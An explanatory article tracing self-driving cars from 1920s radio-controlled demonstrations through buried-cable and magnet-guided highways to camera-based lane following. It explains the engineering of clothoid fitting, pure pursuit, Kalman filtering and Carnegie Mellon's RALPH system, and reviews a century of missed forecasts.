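# Self-driving cars since the 1920s: why following a lane came early and robust driving is still hard

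## What driving requires, and a century of missed forecasts

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors, computers and motors do some or all of a human driver's work. Inventors have demonstrated such cars since the 1920s. At first, a nearby operator steered them by radio. Later cars followed cables under the road surface, and from the 1970s onward they used cameras to follow painted lines. Several companies now run driverless taxis, often called robotaxis in the press, in which nobody is expected to drive.

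In July 1995, a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). Thirty-one years later, driverless cars were far more capable, but on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the taxis of Waymo, which operates in 15 American cities, from every freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department imposed the ban because the cars kept driving into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

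Part of the answer is the difference between steering and driving. The 1995 van steered itself while the two researchers on board worked the throttle and brake. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* mentions this in brackets, and later accounts tend to omit it. Freeman (2017), in *The long road to autonomous vehicles*, wrote that the van went 98 percent of the way without intervention from a human driver. Even the university's anniversary article called the crossing "the same feat" as a 2015 trip on which a car did 99 percent of its own driving.

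### The parts of the task

Engineers commonly divide driving into five jobs. Sensing means detecting the road surface, markings, signals, vehicles and people around the car. Locating means working out where the car is in its lane and on a map. Predicting means estimating what everyone else will do over the next few seconds. Planning means choosing a path and a speed, and control means turning that choice into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes. Errors in one job affect the jobs that follow. If the sensing software labels a waiting cyclist as a signpost, the car will predict that the object will stay where it is, and may plan a path that passes too close.

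In one minute on a town street at 30 miles an hour, a car might spend the first fifteen seconds following a van along a marked lane. Its sensors have to measure its distance from the lane centre and the gap to the van, and its control system has to hold both near a target. Prediction hardly matters, because a van moving at a steady speed will probably keep that speed, and the car's path is simply the lane.

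Then the van stops with its hazard lights flashing. The system can easily measure the distance to it, but it is hard to tell whether the driver is making a delivery, so the car should go round, or has reached the back of a queue, so the car should wait. Going round means crossing the centre line, so the system has to locate the car relative to that line and to the next junction. It also has to predict when the oncoming car will arrive, whether its driver will make room, and whether the van's door is about to open. It then has to plan a path that allows for all of this.

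About forty seconds in, a traffic light turns yellow. The system must determine which of several signals governs its lane, where the stop line is, and whether the car can stop before it. In the last ten seconds, a pedestrian stands at the kerb, looking at a phone. She may step out, stay put, or look up and wave the car through. Steering and braking are trivial here. The difficulty is predicting what she will do, which depends partly on what she expects the car to do.

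The driver had to control the car throughout the minute, but control was nearly the whole job only in the first fifteen seconds. On a quiet motorway, driving can stay like that for an hour.

The formal vocabulary for driving comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It lists six things a driver does in real time: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings and preparing a response; carrying out the response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures. The list excludes choosing a destination or a departure time. The document also separates operational effort, meaning the split-second corrections that hold a car in its lane, from tactical effort, such as deciding whether to overtake. Prediction, which took up most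 of the minute described above, has no entry of its own and has to fit somewhere between preparing a response and planning a manoeuvre.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction, so it can pick up a red signal, a brake light or the words on a sign. But a single image does not record distances, so software has to infer them from apparent size and perspective, from movement between frames, or from the difference between two cameras' views.

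Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and the shift in its frequency gives the speed at which the object and the car are closing. For a car radar working at 77 gigahertz, a closing speed of 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour) raises the echo's frequency by about 15 kilohertz, which electronics can measure directly. Radar measures direction and shape much less accurately, so a large metal structure above the road can look like an obstacle on it. In the 1970s, the American electronics company RCA developed a car radar that at first worked only if the vehicle ahead had a special reflector on its rear bumper. By 1978 the engineers had eliminated the need for the reflector, but, according to Hagley, overpasses could still set off false alarms and carmakers remained unconvinced.

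Lidar measures distance by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. A pulse that bounces off an object 100 metres away returns after about two-thirds of a microsecond, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. Many thousands of pulses a second, sent in different directions, build up a cloud of points that shows the shape and position of a kerb, a cyclist or a traffic cone, but not whether a traffic light is red or green.

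Many driverless systems locate the car by matching what these sensors detect against a stored map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals that is accurate to centimetres. The 1995 team had no such map. According to Carnegie Mellon University, civilian satellite positioning was so approximate at the time that the researchers used it only to calculate their speed.

Better sensors have made three of the five jobs easier: sensing, locating and control, which benefits from faster and more exact measurements. But sensors can't measure what a pedestrian is about to do, so the car still has to predict it.

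### Levels, operating domain and fallback

People use "self-driving" for a car with no driver present, a car whose occupants are not driving, and a car in which a system does any part of the driving. The 1995 van is self-driving only in the last sense. SAE International therefore advises against the word and instead offers six levels that describe how a person and a system share the driving.

| Level | Name | Who steers and sets speed | Who watches the road and responds | Fallback | Operating domain |
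|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
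| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A system's operating domain, formally called its operational design domain, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. The domain can be very small. One SAE International example is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Fallback is what happens when the system cannot continue. Either a person takes over or the car brings itself to a safe stop.

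At Levels 1 and 2 a person in the car must watch the road and remains the driver. People usually call both levels driver assistance, although SAE International uses that name only for Level 1. At Level 3 the person may look away but has to take over when the system signals, normally with at least several seconds' warning. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, so the passenger may be asleep.

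A Level 3 and a Level 4 system can have the same limits and differ only in what happens when they reach them. Suppose a Level 3 motorway system needs visible lane lines, and the lines fade. It can manage briefly with a digital map or by following the car ahead, but if the lines stay missing, it alerts the person to take over. A Level 4 system with the same limits would have to get the car to safety by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder.

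SAE International warns against reading its levels as a ranking of difficulty. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course and barriers keep everything else off it. A Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much harder problem. No test can establish a system's level. The manufacturer assigns it according to what the system is meant to do, so a prototype can count as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it from behind the wheel.

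On this scale, the 1995 van is at Level 1 because it steered while its crew controlled the speed. A driverless taxi is at Level 4. A Level 5 car would be able to drive anywhere a typically skilled person can reasonably drive, and no company operates one.

### The forecasts and what became of them

Norman Bel Geddes gave the first famous date for self-driving cars in *Magic Motorways* (1940). He was the American designer of Futurama, the General Motors exhibit that five million people saw at the New York World's Fair in the summer of 1939. His book described transcontinental roads where cars would travel safely at 50 to 100 miles an hour, even with the driver's hands off the wheel. He set the scene in 1960 but called the date arbitrary, and added that the system "could be built today".

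He blamed nine accidents in ten on human failure. A driver needs about three-quarters of a second to react, he wrote, and in that time a car at 50 miles an hour covers 55 feet. He took his remedy largely from the railways, where signals could already stop a train automatically. Physical barriers would separate the lanes, automatic controls would keep the cars evenly spaced, and every car would have to carry the equipment, because such devices "would do no good just here and there".

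A road like that leaves very little to predict. The Computer History Museum's *Where to?* describes the idea as driving to the freeway normally and using the track-like lanes there. But in his book, Bel Geddes also expected the devices of 1960 to take cars at full speed through dense fog and to help drivers along city streets, where no barrier keeps pedestrians out.

In 1960, the nearest thing to his motorway was a test track in Princeton, New Jersey, where reporters saw RCA's cars drive themselves. RCA's engineers had tested the main elements three years earlier on 300 feet of road in Lincoln, Nebraska. In *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, written after that test, Zworykin and Flory called completely automatic control on limited-access highways "entirely feasible" from a purely technical standpoint. But they were cautious, insisting that the system would have to be introduced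 step by step and mix with ordinary traffic throughout, and they gave no date.

The publicity left out these conditions. Infostory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner* (2016) reprints a 1958 description in which the driver pushes a button marked "Electronic Drive" and can catch up on office work for several hundred miles. In 1960, RCA's magazine, *Electronic Age*, ran the headline "Tomorrow's Thruway Is Here Today!" Later accounts of the Princeton demonstration say commercial use was expected in 1975. A Chicago Tribune strip from October 1961, reprinted by Gizmodo, said that a 100-mile test route might be running by 1964 and major systems by 1975, but drivers were still steering for themselves in 1975.

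Robert Cosgriff, who led a project on roads with built-in electronics at Ohio State University, reportedly said in 1966 that his system could be ready for a public road in 15 years, or about 1981. The remark comes from secondary accounts, so it deserves less weight than the printed statements. By 1981, the more promising research had shifted from equipping roads to equipping cars. In 1977, a Japanese laboratory had demonstrated a vehicle that used two cameras to follow street markings at up to 30 kilometres an hour.

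Dean Pomerleau, one of the two researchers aboard the 1995 van, recalled to Carnegie Mellon University that his team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015. Speaking in 2015, he thought that prediction had not been far off and put "commercially available autonomous vehicles" another five or ten years away. His second forecast arguably came true, since by 2025 people in several American cities could pay for a ride in a driverless taxi. But the two forecasts were for different things. A taxi service with a limited operating domain counts as a commercially available autonomous vehicle but not as fully autonomous driving, which, taken literally, means Level 5.

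Company promises of the 2010s had the same ambiguity. Google projected that it would release self-driving technology in 2018, according to Popular Science (2013). A year before that deadline, experts Freeman consulted still considered the technology closer to the research laboratory than to widespread use. Ford and Volkswagen cut back their plans in 2022, and General Motors' driverless taxi company, Cruise, shut down in 2024. Google's project became Waymo, which put driverless cars on the road later than planned and only in chosen places. Whether that counts as a missed forecast depends on what Google meant by "release", which a buyer in 2013 could easily have taken to mean a car that would go anywhere.

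Most of these forecasts started from something that worked. RCA's test car did follow its cable, and the van did steer across a continent. But each forecaster took one part of driving for the whole. Zworykin and Flory came closest to writing this assumption down when they observed that on a modern turnpike the driver is "reduced essentially to an automaton", there to guide the car and hold a fixed speed. That is about right for the first fifteen seconds behind the van, but it leaves out the other forty-five.

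## Guidance from outside the car: radio, buried cables and automated highways

The first cars to run with nobody inside could not sense the road. For most of the twentieth century, no computer able to interpret a street scene would fit in a car, so engineers had to move the driver's work outside it. Some had a person control the car by radio. Others built guidance into the road and tried to keep everything unexpected off it, so that the rest of the driver's work would be unnecessary.

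### Radio control

In August 1921, engineers from the US Army's air service ran a three-wheeled, coffin-shaped vehicle through the streets of Dayton, Ohio, with nobody aboard. An operator controlled it by radio from an army truck, which had to stay within about 30 metres of it, according to The Drive's *The Untold History of the First Driverless Car Crash*.

Francis Houdina, a former army electrical engineer, tried the same thing with a full-sized car in New York in the summer of 1925. According to Time's *Science* column, a second car followed, sending two sets of radio waves. Antennae on the empty car picked them up and tripped circuit-breakers, which switched on small electric motors attached to the steering wheel, clutch, brake, gears and horn.

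The car wandered from side to side down Broadway and then down Fifth Avenue. Jalopnik's *The Man Who Tested The First Driverless Car In 1925* quotes the New York Times report, in which two trucks and a milk wagon moved to the kerb to get out of the way. At 47th Street Houdina lunged for the steering wheel, but the car still hit another one full of cameramen. At 43rd Street it barely missed a fire engine. The police advised him to postpone his experiments, but the car was soon running by radio again on the drives of Central Park.

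Anthony Townsend, a researcher at Cornell Tech, told Roos, a writer for the History website, that he sees similarities between this failure and the malfunctions of today's driverless cars, but the similarities are limited. When a modern car fails to avoid a fire engine, its software has usually misread the scene or planned badly. Houdina's car had nobody at the wheel, but it had no sensors and did not steer itself. A person in the following car did the sensing, locating, predicting and planning, and chose every movement of the controls.

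Moving the driver to another vehicle also made the job harder. The operator saw the traffic from behind, felt nothing through the steering and depended on a radio link that could fail. J. J. Lynch, a former rodeo champion and film stuntman, began touring with a radio-controlled "Phantom Car" in 1931 and had shown it in 37 of the 48 states by 1949. In the summer of 1932 he demonstrated it to about 3,000 people at an airfield in Hanover, Pennsylvania. He later testified that he had given some 150 earlier performances without an accident. At Hanover, The Drive recounts, the car sped off at more than four times the intended speed, passed out of radio range and ran into the crowd, with nobody aboard to brake and no way of stopping itself.

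Lynch often appeared at road-safety events, where he presented the empty car as a model for motorists because it obeyed every traffic rule, although he was controlling it himself.

### The buried cable

The designers of General Motors' Futurama exhibit used radio only to keep cars a safe distance apart and relied on the shape of the road to steer them. The barriers between lanes curved upwards to a height of three or four feet, so each lane resembled a trough. A car that drifted would start to climb the curve, and gravity would ease it back. Jameson Wetmore, whose history of automated highways appeared in Automotive History Review (2003), found little evidence that anyone took this idea beyond the model. But later systems used the same principle of pushing a car back harder the further it strayed from the centre.

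In the system that RCA's Zworykin and Flory described, a cable buried along the centre of the lane carries a high-frequency alternating current, which creates an alternating magnetic field. The field induces a voltage in two pickup coils, one on each side of the car, and the voltage is higher in the coil nearer the cable. A circuit subtracts one voltage from the other. When the car is centred, the two cancel out and the wheels stay straight. When it drifts, one voltage rises and the other falls, and the sign and size of the difference show which way the car has moved and roughly how far. This difference controls the power steering, which turns the wheels until the voltages balance again.

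Even a small error produces a strong signal, because the field around a long wire is inversely proportional to the distance from it. Suppose the coils sit 18 inches either side of the cable, ignoring their height above the road. If the car drifts six inches to the right, its left coil is 12 inches from the cable and its right coil is 24 inches away. The field at the left coil is then twice as strong as the field at the right.

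In 1960, according to The Engineer, Flory also proposed giving each lane its own frequency, so that a car could change route by switching frequencies.

*Hands off the wheel* (Hicks, 2021) traces the first highway demonstration to Leland Hancock, a traffic engineer for the state of Nebraska, who read a magazine article about Zworykin's research in 1953 and spent four years writing letters. On 10 October 1957, 83 people watched a member of RCA's team drive a Chevrolet with a blacked-out windscreen along the prepared road outside Lincoln. The car had the coils but no steering motor. The cable's signal moved a needle on a meter, and the driver turned the wheel to keep the needle in place. A bell rang and a light flashed when he got too close to the car ahead.

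In January 1958, General Motors engineers Joseph Bidwell and Roy Cataldo buried a cable in a test track near Detroit. They mounted two probes under a Chevrolet's front bumper and put an analog computer in the glove box to convert the probes' signals into steering commands. On 14 February, according to a company press release that Wetmore quotes, the car steered itself along a one-mile road and round the banked loops at either end.

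General Motors' *Flight of the Firebirds* (1959), a booklet for employees, presents that run as proof of only one element of a larger scheme. The company's next show car, Firebird III, combined steering guided by a buried cable with a system that held a preset speed. The booklet describes this combination as approaching what complete automatic highway control required, though neither system could detect another car.

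Britain's Road Research Laboratory also laid a cable in its test track at Crowthorne. Its best-known guided car was a Citroën DS. *Test Of Robot Car*, a newspaper report from May 1961, describes a car that steered itself round sharp bends while its driver worked the gears and pedals. In a second car, a driver with a blind over the windscreen steered by watching a pointer, much as in Nebraska, and called it "wonderful for driving in the fog". Commercial Motor's *Electronic Vehicle Control is a Reality* noted that a film of mud or a layer of grit over the cable did not affect the signal.

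*A System for Automatic Vehicle Lateral Guidance*, by Olson, Sapp and Flaig at Ohio State University, describes a system that used two wires eight feet apart instead of one cable. A coil on the car's bumper measured the sideways part of the magnetic field, which is zero midway between the wires and grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the centre. The engineers also added a filter that anticipated the coming error, because a car that reacts only to its present error cannot track a curve well. In 1967, on two miles of road without steel reinforcement, they deliberately disturbed the steering at 65 miles an hour. The car strayed 0.4 feet from the centre and settled in under two seconds.

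They then moved to an unopened stretch of Interstate 70, where the concrete contained steel mesh. The magnetic field induced currents in the steel, and those currents produced a second field that alternately weakened and strengthened the first. A car travelling straight but one foot off centre would receive signals placing it anywhere from six inches to more than a foot off, in a cycle that repeated every 15 feet.

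Making the steering less sensitive smoothed the ride but made the car slow to correct itself. Olson and colleagues combined lower sensitivity with a circuit that partly compensated for the steel, and the car ran smoothly even over bridges. But on a gentle curve at nearly 70 miles an hour, it strayed about 2.5 feet from the centre. A car 6.5 feet wide in a 12-foot lane has only 2.75 feet to spare on each side.

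### Why the cables stayed on test tracks

In 1960, RCA put the cost of equipping a road at about $100,000 a mile, or a tenth of the cost of building it, plus $100 to $1,000 for each car. Bunk's *The 100-Year History of Self-Driving Vehicles* gives a much higher estimate of up to $200,000 per lane-mile, or $800,000 a mile on a four-lane highway. That might have added more than 40 percent to the cost of the Interstate system.

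Wetmore argues in Automotive History Review that cost was not the main obstacle, since growing markets and better production methods have made many other technologies cheaper. But neither motorists nor states had a reason to start this market. An equipped car offered no benefit on an ordinary road, and a state gained nothing from burying cables until enough motorists had bought equipped cars.

Zworykin and Flory had anticipated this and proposed introducing the system in stages. At first, lights along the road would come on behind each passing car to warn the driver following it, and neither car would need any equipment. Later, cars with a radio receiver would sound a buzzer, and eventually the signal would control the accelerator and brakes. The plan was sensible, but it needed other states to join in. Nebraska had spent only about $500 on its test, and no other state followed. Hicks reports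 that in June 1958 Flory complained in a letter to Hancock of a "rapidly expanding tangle of administrative troubles on the national scale". Highway officials were also horrified at the thought of digging up their new roads, according to a magazine article from the same year cited by Wetmore. By the late 1960s, carmakers were putting their research money into meeting new federal rules on safety and, soon afterwards, on emissions and fuel consumption.

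Even a fully equipped road would have carried some vehicles without equipment. A car that has only coils and a steering motor will follow its cable into a stopped truck. To detect vehicles ahead, RCA buried roughly car-sized wire loops in the lane. A vehicle passing over a loop changes the loop's electrical properties even if it carries no special equipment, and the road can then send a warning signal to the car behind.

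This solved part of the problem by making the road far more complicated. With a loop every 20 feet or so, a mile of lane needs about 260 loops, and all of them have to work. L. N. Ress, Nebraska's state engineer, reported a 101-day trial in his part of the paper by Zworykin and Flory. With a badly adjusted circuit, the equipment's vehicle count came within about 3 percent of an ordinary traffic counter's. That error is acceptable in a traffic survey but not in a system for preventing collisions. The loops respond to metal, so they would miss a pedestrian, a deer or a fallen branch.

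Companies did use buried cables on private ground. In November 1971, the engineering company Bendix began running electric vans on a wired test road more than a mile long, according to Hagerty's *A half century ago, Bendix tested autonomous EVs*. Chrysler used a wire-guided track in Michigan to drive cars over surfaces rough enough to injure human drivers. Wetmore found that several of these cars had left the course despite triple safeguards for shutting them down. One went over a bank into a parking lot and hit several trucks, and Chrysler could not fully explain why.

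### The automated highway of the 1990s

In 1991, Congress ordered the US Department of Transportation to have a fully automated road or test track in operation by 1997. Traffic was growing faster than the road network, and supporters hoped that automated cars could use the existing road space more efficiently. According to the Transportation Research Board's official review of the project, *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), the department formed a consortium of nine organisations in 1994, led by General Motors, to choose and test a preferred design within seven years of the project's start.

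In its best-known demonstration, the consortium used permanent magnets, which need no current, instead of a cable in the centre of the lane. Sensors on the car detect each magnet as they pass over it, and the strength of its field indicates how far the car is from the centre.

The cars travelled in platoons, which are groups with only a few metres between vehicles. A car five metres long with a 6.5-metre gap behind it takes up 11.5 metres of lane, so at 105 kilometres an hour about 9,100 cars could pass each hour in a continuous line. But platoons need longer gaps between them in case one has to stop suddenly. With 60 metres between groups of eight, the flow falls to about 5,800 cars an hour, which is still well over twice the 2,200 that the consortium assumed for a lane of human drivers.

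The consortium's computer models gave figures from 2,300 to 11,000 cars an hour for platoons, with the highest for the largest groups. These results were preliminary, and the models left out trucks and vehicles joining or leaving the road along the way. Most of the gain also depended on reserving lanes for automated cars, as the models showed little improvement when these cars were mixed with ordinary traffic.

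The public demonstration, Demo '97, took place in August 1997 on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego. The organisers closed the two lanes to all other traffic, and concrete barriers separated them from the rest of the motorway. Eight Buicks, spaced 6.5 metres apart, followed the magnets at 65 miles an hour. Other teams ran cars that followed radar-reflective tape or relied mainly on their own sensors.

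Ferlis (2007), in *The Dream of an Automated Highway*, wrote that more than 20 vehicles "operated flawlessly for 4 days". Wetmore's account is more specific and less flattering. He reports that staff inspected the road between runs and that bad weather halted the demonstration. Most of the drivers were specially trained US Army test drivers, and every driver had a button attached to one hand for switching the system off, which they used more than once. Wetmore assisted the committee that reviewed the programme. The committee, which held its first meeting at the demonstration, judged that the organisers had designed the event more to display the technology than to assess it.

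In December 1997 the department announced that it would withdraw its funding. It wanted to concentrate on safety devices that could reach drivers sooner, such as collision warnings, and research money was short because the 1991 act had expired. The committee agreed with the decision. It concluded that the consortium was unlikely to settle on a design in seven years and could not objectively evaluate automated highways while also being required to promote them.

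Automated highways also faced the old problem of equipping roads and cars together, now at greater expense. State officials told the consortium that they doubted they could justify lanes reserved for automated vehicles. Ferlis noted that new lanes would be underused until enough people had bought suitable cars. Converting existing lanes would worsen congestion for everyone else.

The cables and magnets showed that a car could hold its lane at motorway speed if the road supplied a suitable signal. They did this by removing most of the other work of driving, an approach Ferlis describes as simplifying the environment. Physical barriers would keep out people, animals and other vehicles, leaving engineers with "known" problems: staying in the lane, following the car ahead and returning control to the driver at the exit. The car's path was also set in advance, so a crew would have to provide a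 new line of magnets before routing traffic around roadworks.

The consortium also considered cars that would drive themselves in ordinary lanes using their own sensors, and Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated such vehicles at San Diego. Although they offered little of the extra capacity that had attracted Congress, the first buyer could use one on existing roads without waiting for a state to rebuild them or for other motorists to buy one too. However, the car would have to cope with everything the barriers had kept out.

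## How a car follows a lane by camera

A painted line can guide a car in much the same way as a buried cable. Most motorways already have lines on both sides of every lane, and a camera can pick them up well ahead of the car. A pickup coil measures only how far the car has strayed at that moment, whereas an image also shows the next bend. But a coil's voltage can drive a steering motor almost directly, while software must first work out which brightness values in an image belong to the lane.

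### From the image to the steering wheel

The software usually starts by finding edges, which are places where the brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. A white line on dark asphalt has two edges a few pixels apart, one where the brightness rises and one where it falls. The software can discard most other edges, such as the border of a shadow, by keeping only pairs that are the right distance apart for a painted line.

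The system then converts each edge's position in the image into a position on the road. On a flat road, the distance to a point depends only on how far below the horizon the point appears. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road with a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, a point 130 pixels below the horizon is 10 metres away, and a point 65 pixels below it is 20 metres away. At 20 metres, an error of one pixel sideways is 2 centimetres on the road, while one pixel up or down is about 30 centimetres. Lane following depends mostly on sideways position, which a camera measures more accurately than distance.

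Next, the software fits a smooth curve through the points. German engineers build fast roads largely from clothoids, which are curves that tighten or straighten at a constant rate, so a driver can follow them by turning the wheel steadily. Close to the car, the sideways position y of the lane centre at a distance x ahead is roughly:

y = y₀ + θx + C₀x²/2 + C₁x³/6

Here y₀ is the sideways distance from the car to the lane centre, θ is the angle between the car's heading and the lane, C₀ is the lane's curvature at the car, and C₁ is the rate at which that curvature changes. The software can steer using these four numbers alone. Curvature is one divided by the radius, so on a steady bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the lane curves 45 centimetres sideways over the next 30 metres.

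One common way to turn them into a steering angle is pure pursuit. The software picks a target on the lane's centre line some distance ahead and steers along the circular arc that leads to it. Only one such arc starts at the rear axle in the direction the car is pointing and passes through the target. Its radius is d / (2 sin α), where d is the distance to the target and α is the angle between the car's heading and the target. A car whose axles are a distance L apart follows a circle of radius R when the tangent of its front wheels' angle equals L / R. Together, these give the pure-pursuit law:

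steering angle = arctan(2L sin α / d)

Suppose the axles are 2.8 metres apart and the target is 20 metres away and half a metre to one side. Then sin α is 0.5 / 20, or 0.025, and the arc has a radius of 400 metres. The steering angle is arctan(0.007), or about 0.4 degrees. In a car whose steering wheel turns 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, that means turning the steering wheel 6 degrees.

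The look-ahead distance is a compromise between quick correction and smooth steering. If the target is half a metre to the side but only 10 metres ahead, the steering angle is four times as large, at 1.6 degrees. The car returns to the centre sooner, but any error in the measured position also has four times the effect. A distant target makes the steering smoother, but the car is slow to correct itself and tends to cut the corner as it enters a bend.

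### Why small errors rarely matter

A fraction of a second later, the camera supplies another image and the software calculates a new arc from the car's new position, so the car never follows any of these arcs to its end.

A car travelling at 20 metres a second and correcting its steering ten times a second moves 2 metres between corrections. If the software misplaces the lane centre by 10 centimetres in one image, the wrong steering angle moves the car sideways by only about a millimetre and turns it by about 0.06 degrees over those 2 metres. The next image shows the effect of that mistake, so the next correction removes it.

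Genuine offsets shrink quickly too. If the steering responds at once and the look-ahead distance is 20 metres, a car that starts parallel to the lane and half a metre off centre will be about 25 centimetres off after 20 metres and about 3 centimetres off after 40 metres, which takes two seconds. Without correction, a car pointing half a degree away from the lane's direction would reach the line in about five seconds at the same speed, assuming it had 2.75 feet of clearance on each side, as Ohio State's test car did.

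Frequent correction does not help when the same error recurs in every image. If the software mistakes a repaired seam in the asphalt for the lane line, it repeats the mistake with each new image, and the car accurately follows the seam instead of the lane line. Correction also has to be prompt. A car moving at 10 metres a second travels 100 metres between corrections if its computer takes ten seconds to process each image, and most computers in the early 1980s were slower than that.

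### Predicting the next image

Ernst Dickmanns, a control engineer at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, decided that his system must process about ten images a second on the computers he had, and he reduced the computation until it could. Dickmanns (2015) recalls in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* that almost every other group took many seconds or even minutes to process a single image and hoped that faster computers would solve the problem.

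He did this by treating the car and road as a moving system whose behaviour he could calculate. If the car is travelling at 25 metres a second and pointing half a degree left of the lane, 80 milliseconds later it will be 2 metres further on and 1.7 centimetres further left. From this, the software calculates where the edges of the lane lines should appear in the next image and searches only small windows around those places. An early version of the equipment could read up to six windows of 32 by 32 pixels, which together cover about a ninth of a 240-by-240 image.

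The edges are seldom exactly where the software predicted. If one appears three pixels to the right, the software uses part of the difference to correct its estimates of the car's offset and heading and the road's curvature, then bases its next prediction on the new estimates. The more the engineers trust the measurements compared with the model, the larger the correction. Control engineers had used this procedure, known as a Kalman filter, since the 1960s, and Dickmanns applied it to sequences of images.

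The method also gives a steadier estimate of how fast the car is drifting sideways than comparing one measured position with the next. If each position may be wrong by 2 centimetres, two positions measured 80 milliseconds apart can give a sideways speed that is wrong by half a metre a second. In Dickmanns' method, the speed is part of the model, and many small corrections gradually bring it into line with the images.

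Dickmanns deliberately chose the Autobahn, which had no pedestrians, cyclists, crossroads or traffic lights, and whose bends followed known design rules. High speed was manageable. At 10 metres a second and ten images a second, the car moves only a metre between images, so the software can measure the same slice of road 25 times as the car approaches from 30 metres away to 5. He considered the Autobahn visually simple but still useful, because people drove to work on it every day. That choice explains much of his early success, but it also meant his cars did not have to deal with most of what happens on a town street.

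### How RALPH tested nine curves

The Carnegie Mellon van that crossed the United States in 1995 used a different method. Its software, RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), tried several possible bends in the road and kept the one that best fitted the image. Dean Pomerleau had previously trained a neural network, ALVINN, to steer, but it needed about two minutes of retraining whenever the road's appearance changed. Tsugawa's *A Technological History of Automated Driving of Automobiles* (2015) says the van steered with a neural network. But Todd Jochem, who made the trip with Pomerleau, recalls in Crowe and Jochem's *Back to the Future* (2015) that Pomerleau abandoned ALVINN and built RALPH from scratch in the first months of 1995.

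*System and method for estimating lateral position*, Pomerleau's patent on the method, describes each step. The software selects a patch of road that reaches as far as the car will travel in 2.5 seconds, or 220 feet at 60 miles an hour. In the camera's view, this patch narrows towards the horizon. The software averages groups of pixels to turn the patch into a coarse overhead view, 32 pixels wide and 30 high, in which parallel lines on the road stay parallel.

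The software then makes nine copies of the image and assumes a different road curvature for each. If the road bends to the right with a radius of 1,700 feet, the lane 100 feet ahead will be about 3 feet to the right of where it would be on a straight road. The software slides each row of pixels back to undo the assumed bend. If the assumption is right, every lane line becomes a straight vertical stripe.

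To find the straightest copy, the software adds up the brightness in each column. Vertical stripes make some columns much brighter or darker than their neighbours, while slanting stripes blur across several columns. Each copy's score is the sum of the five largest jumps between neighbouring columns, and the software picks the copy with the highest score. If that copy assumes a bend at either end of the range, the software also tests sharper bends. The nine assumptions normally include the one picked for the previous image, so RALPH, like Dickmanns' system, makes use of the fact that roads change gradually.

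The winning copy's column totals form a profile of the road from left to right. The software compares this with a stored profile recorded when the car was centred, sliding one against the other a centimetre at a time. If they match best after a shift of two centimetres to the right, the car is two centimetres too far to the left. The system combines this offset with the curvature to produce a steering command, according to the Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler*.

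The method can work without painted lines because oil stains, tyre tracks and the edge of the road also produce stripes, as long as they run parallel to the lane. The software blends 1 percent of the latest profile into the stored one each time, so it adapts to gradual changes in light. For sudden changes, such as new asphalt or deep shadow, it builds a second profile in advance from the most distant part of the image. A low score for all nine curves indicates that the image contains little for the system to follow.

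### The trials, 1977 to 1998

The first of the well-known camera-guided cars came from the Mechanical Engineering Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan. It detected the guard rails beside a test track and ran at 30 kilometres an hour, as Sadayuki Tsugawa, one of its engineers, records in his own history. Many other histories say that in 1977 it followed street markings, and they disagree about its speed. *Autonomous Navigation of the Vehicle with Vision System* (1991), by Yatabe, Hirose and Tsugawa, who all worked on the car, gives the same top speed as Tsugawa's history. It explains that two cameras, one above the other, located objects between 5 and 20 metres ahead by triangulation. The software then looked up the best steering response in a table.

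Dickmanns's lower speed of about 10 kilometres an hour comes from experiments in the 1980s in which, according to Tsugawa, the same car navigated routes of 200 to 300 metres and scanned for obstacles. The report that the car followed lane markings probably refers to a later vehicle. ITS Asia-Pacific's *1970 Intelligent Vehicle (Japan)* describes three Japanese vehicles together, and the second, from the late 1980s, followed lane markings.

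Dickmanns' group bought a five-tonne van in 1984 and named it VaMoRs. In 1987 the motorway authority in Munich offered the group more than 20 kilometres of new Autobahn near Dingolfing that was paved but could not open because a bridge was behind schedule. Some of the lane markings were missing. The van controlled both its steering and its speed, and reached 96 kilometres an hour, the limit of its engine. According to *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002), this result persuaded the planners of Prometheus, a large European research programme, to adopt cameras and drop their plans for steering by buried wires.

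Prometheus ended with a demonstration near Paris in October 1994. Two Mercedes saloons, Daimler-Benz's VITA-2 and the Munich group's VaMP, drove in ordinary traffic on a three-lane motorway at up to 130 kilometres an hour. VITA-2 carried 18 cameras, and VaMP used about 60 small processors. Dickmanns reports that the cars covered thousands of kilometres during the demonstration. People on board sometimes intervened.

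In 1995 VaMP drove from Munich to Denmark. Tsugawa, citing the team's own 1996 paper, gives the destination as Odense, though popular accounts describe a round trip to Copenhagen. The car drove itself for more than 1,600 of the 1,700 kilometres, at an average of 120 kilometres an hour, and changed lanes more than 400 times.

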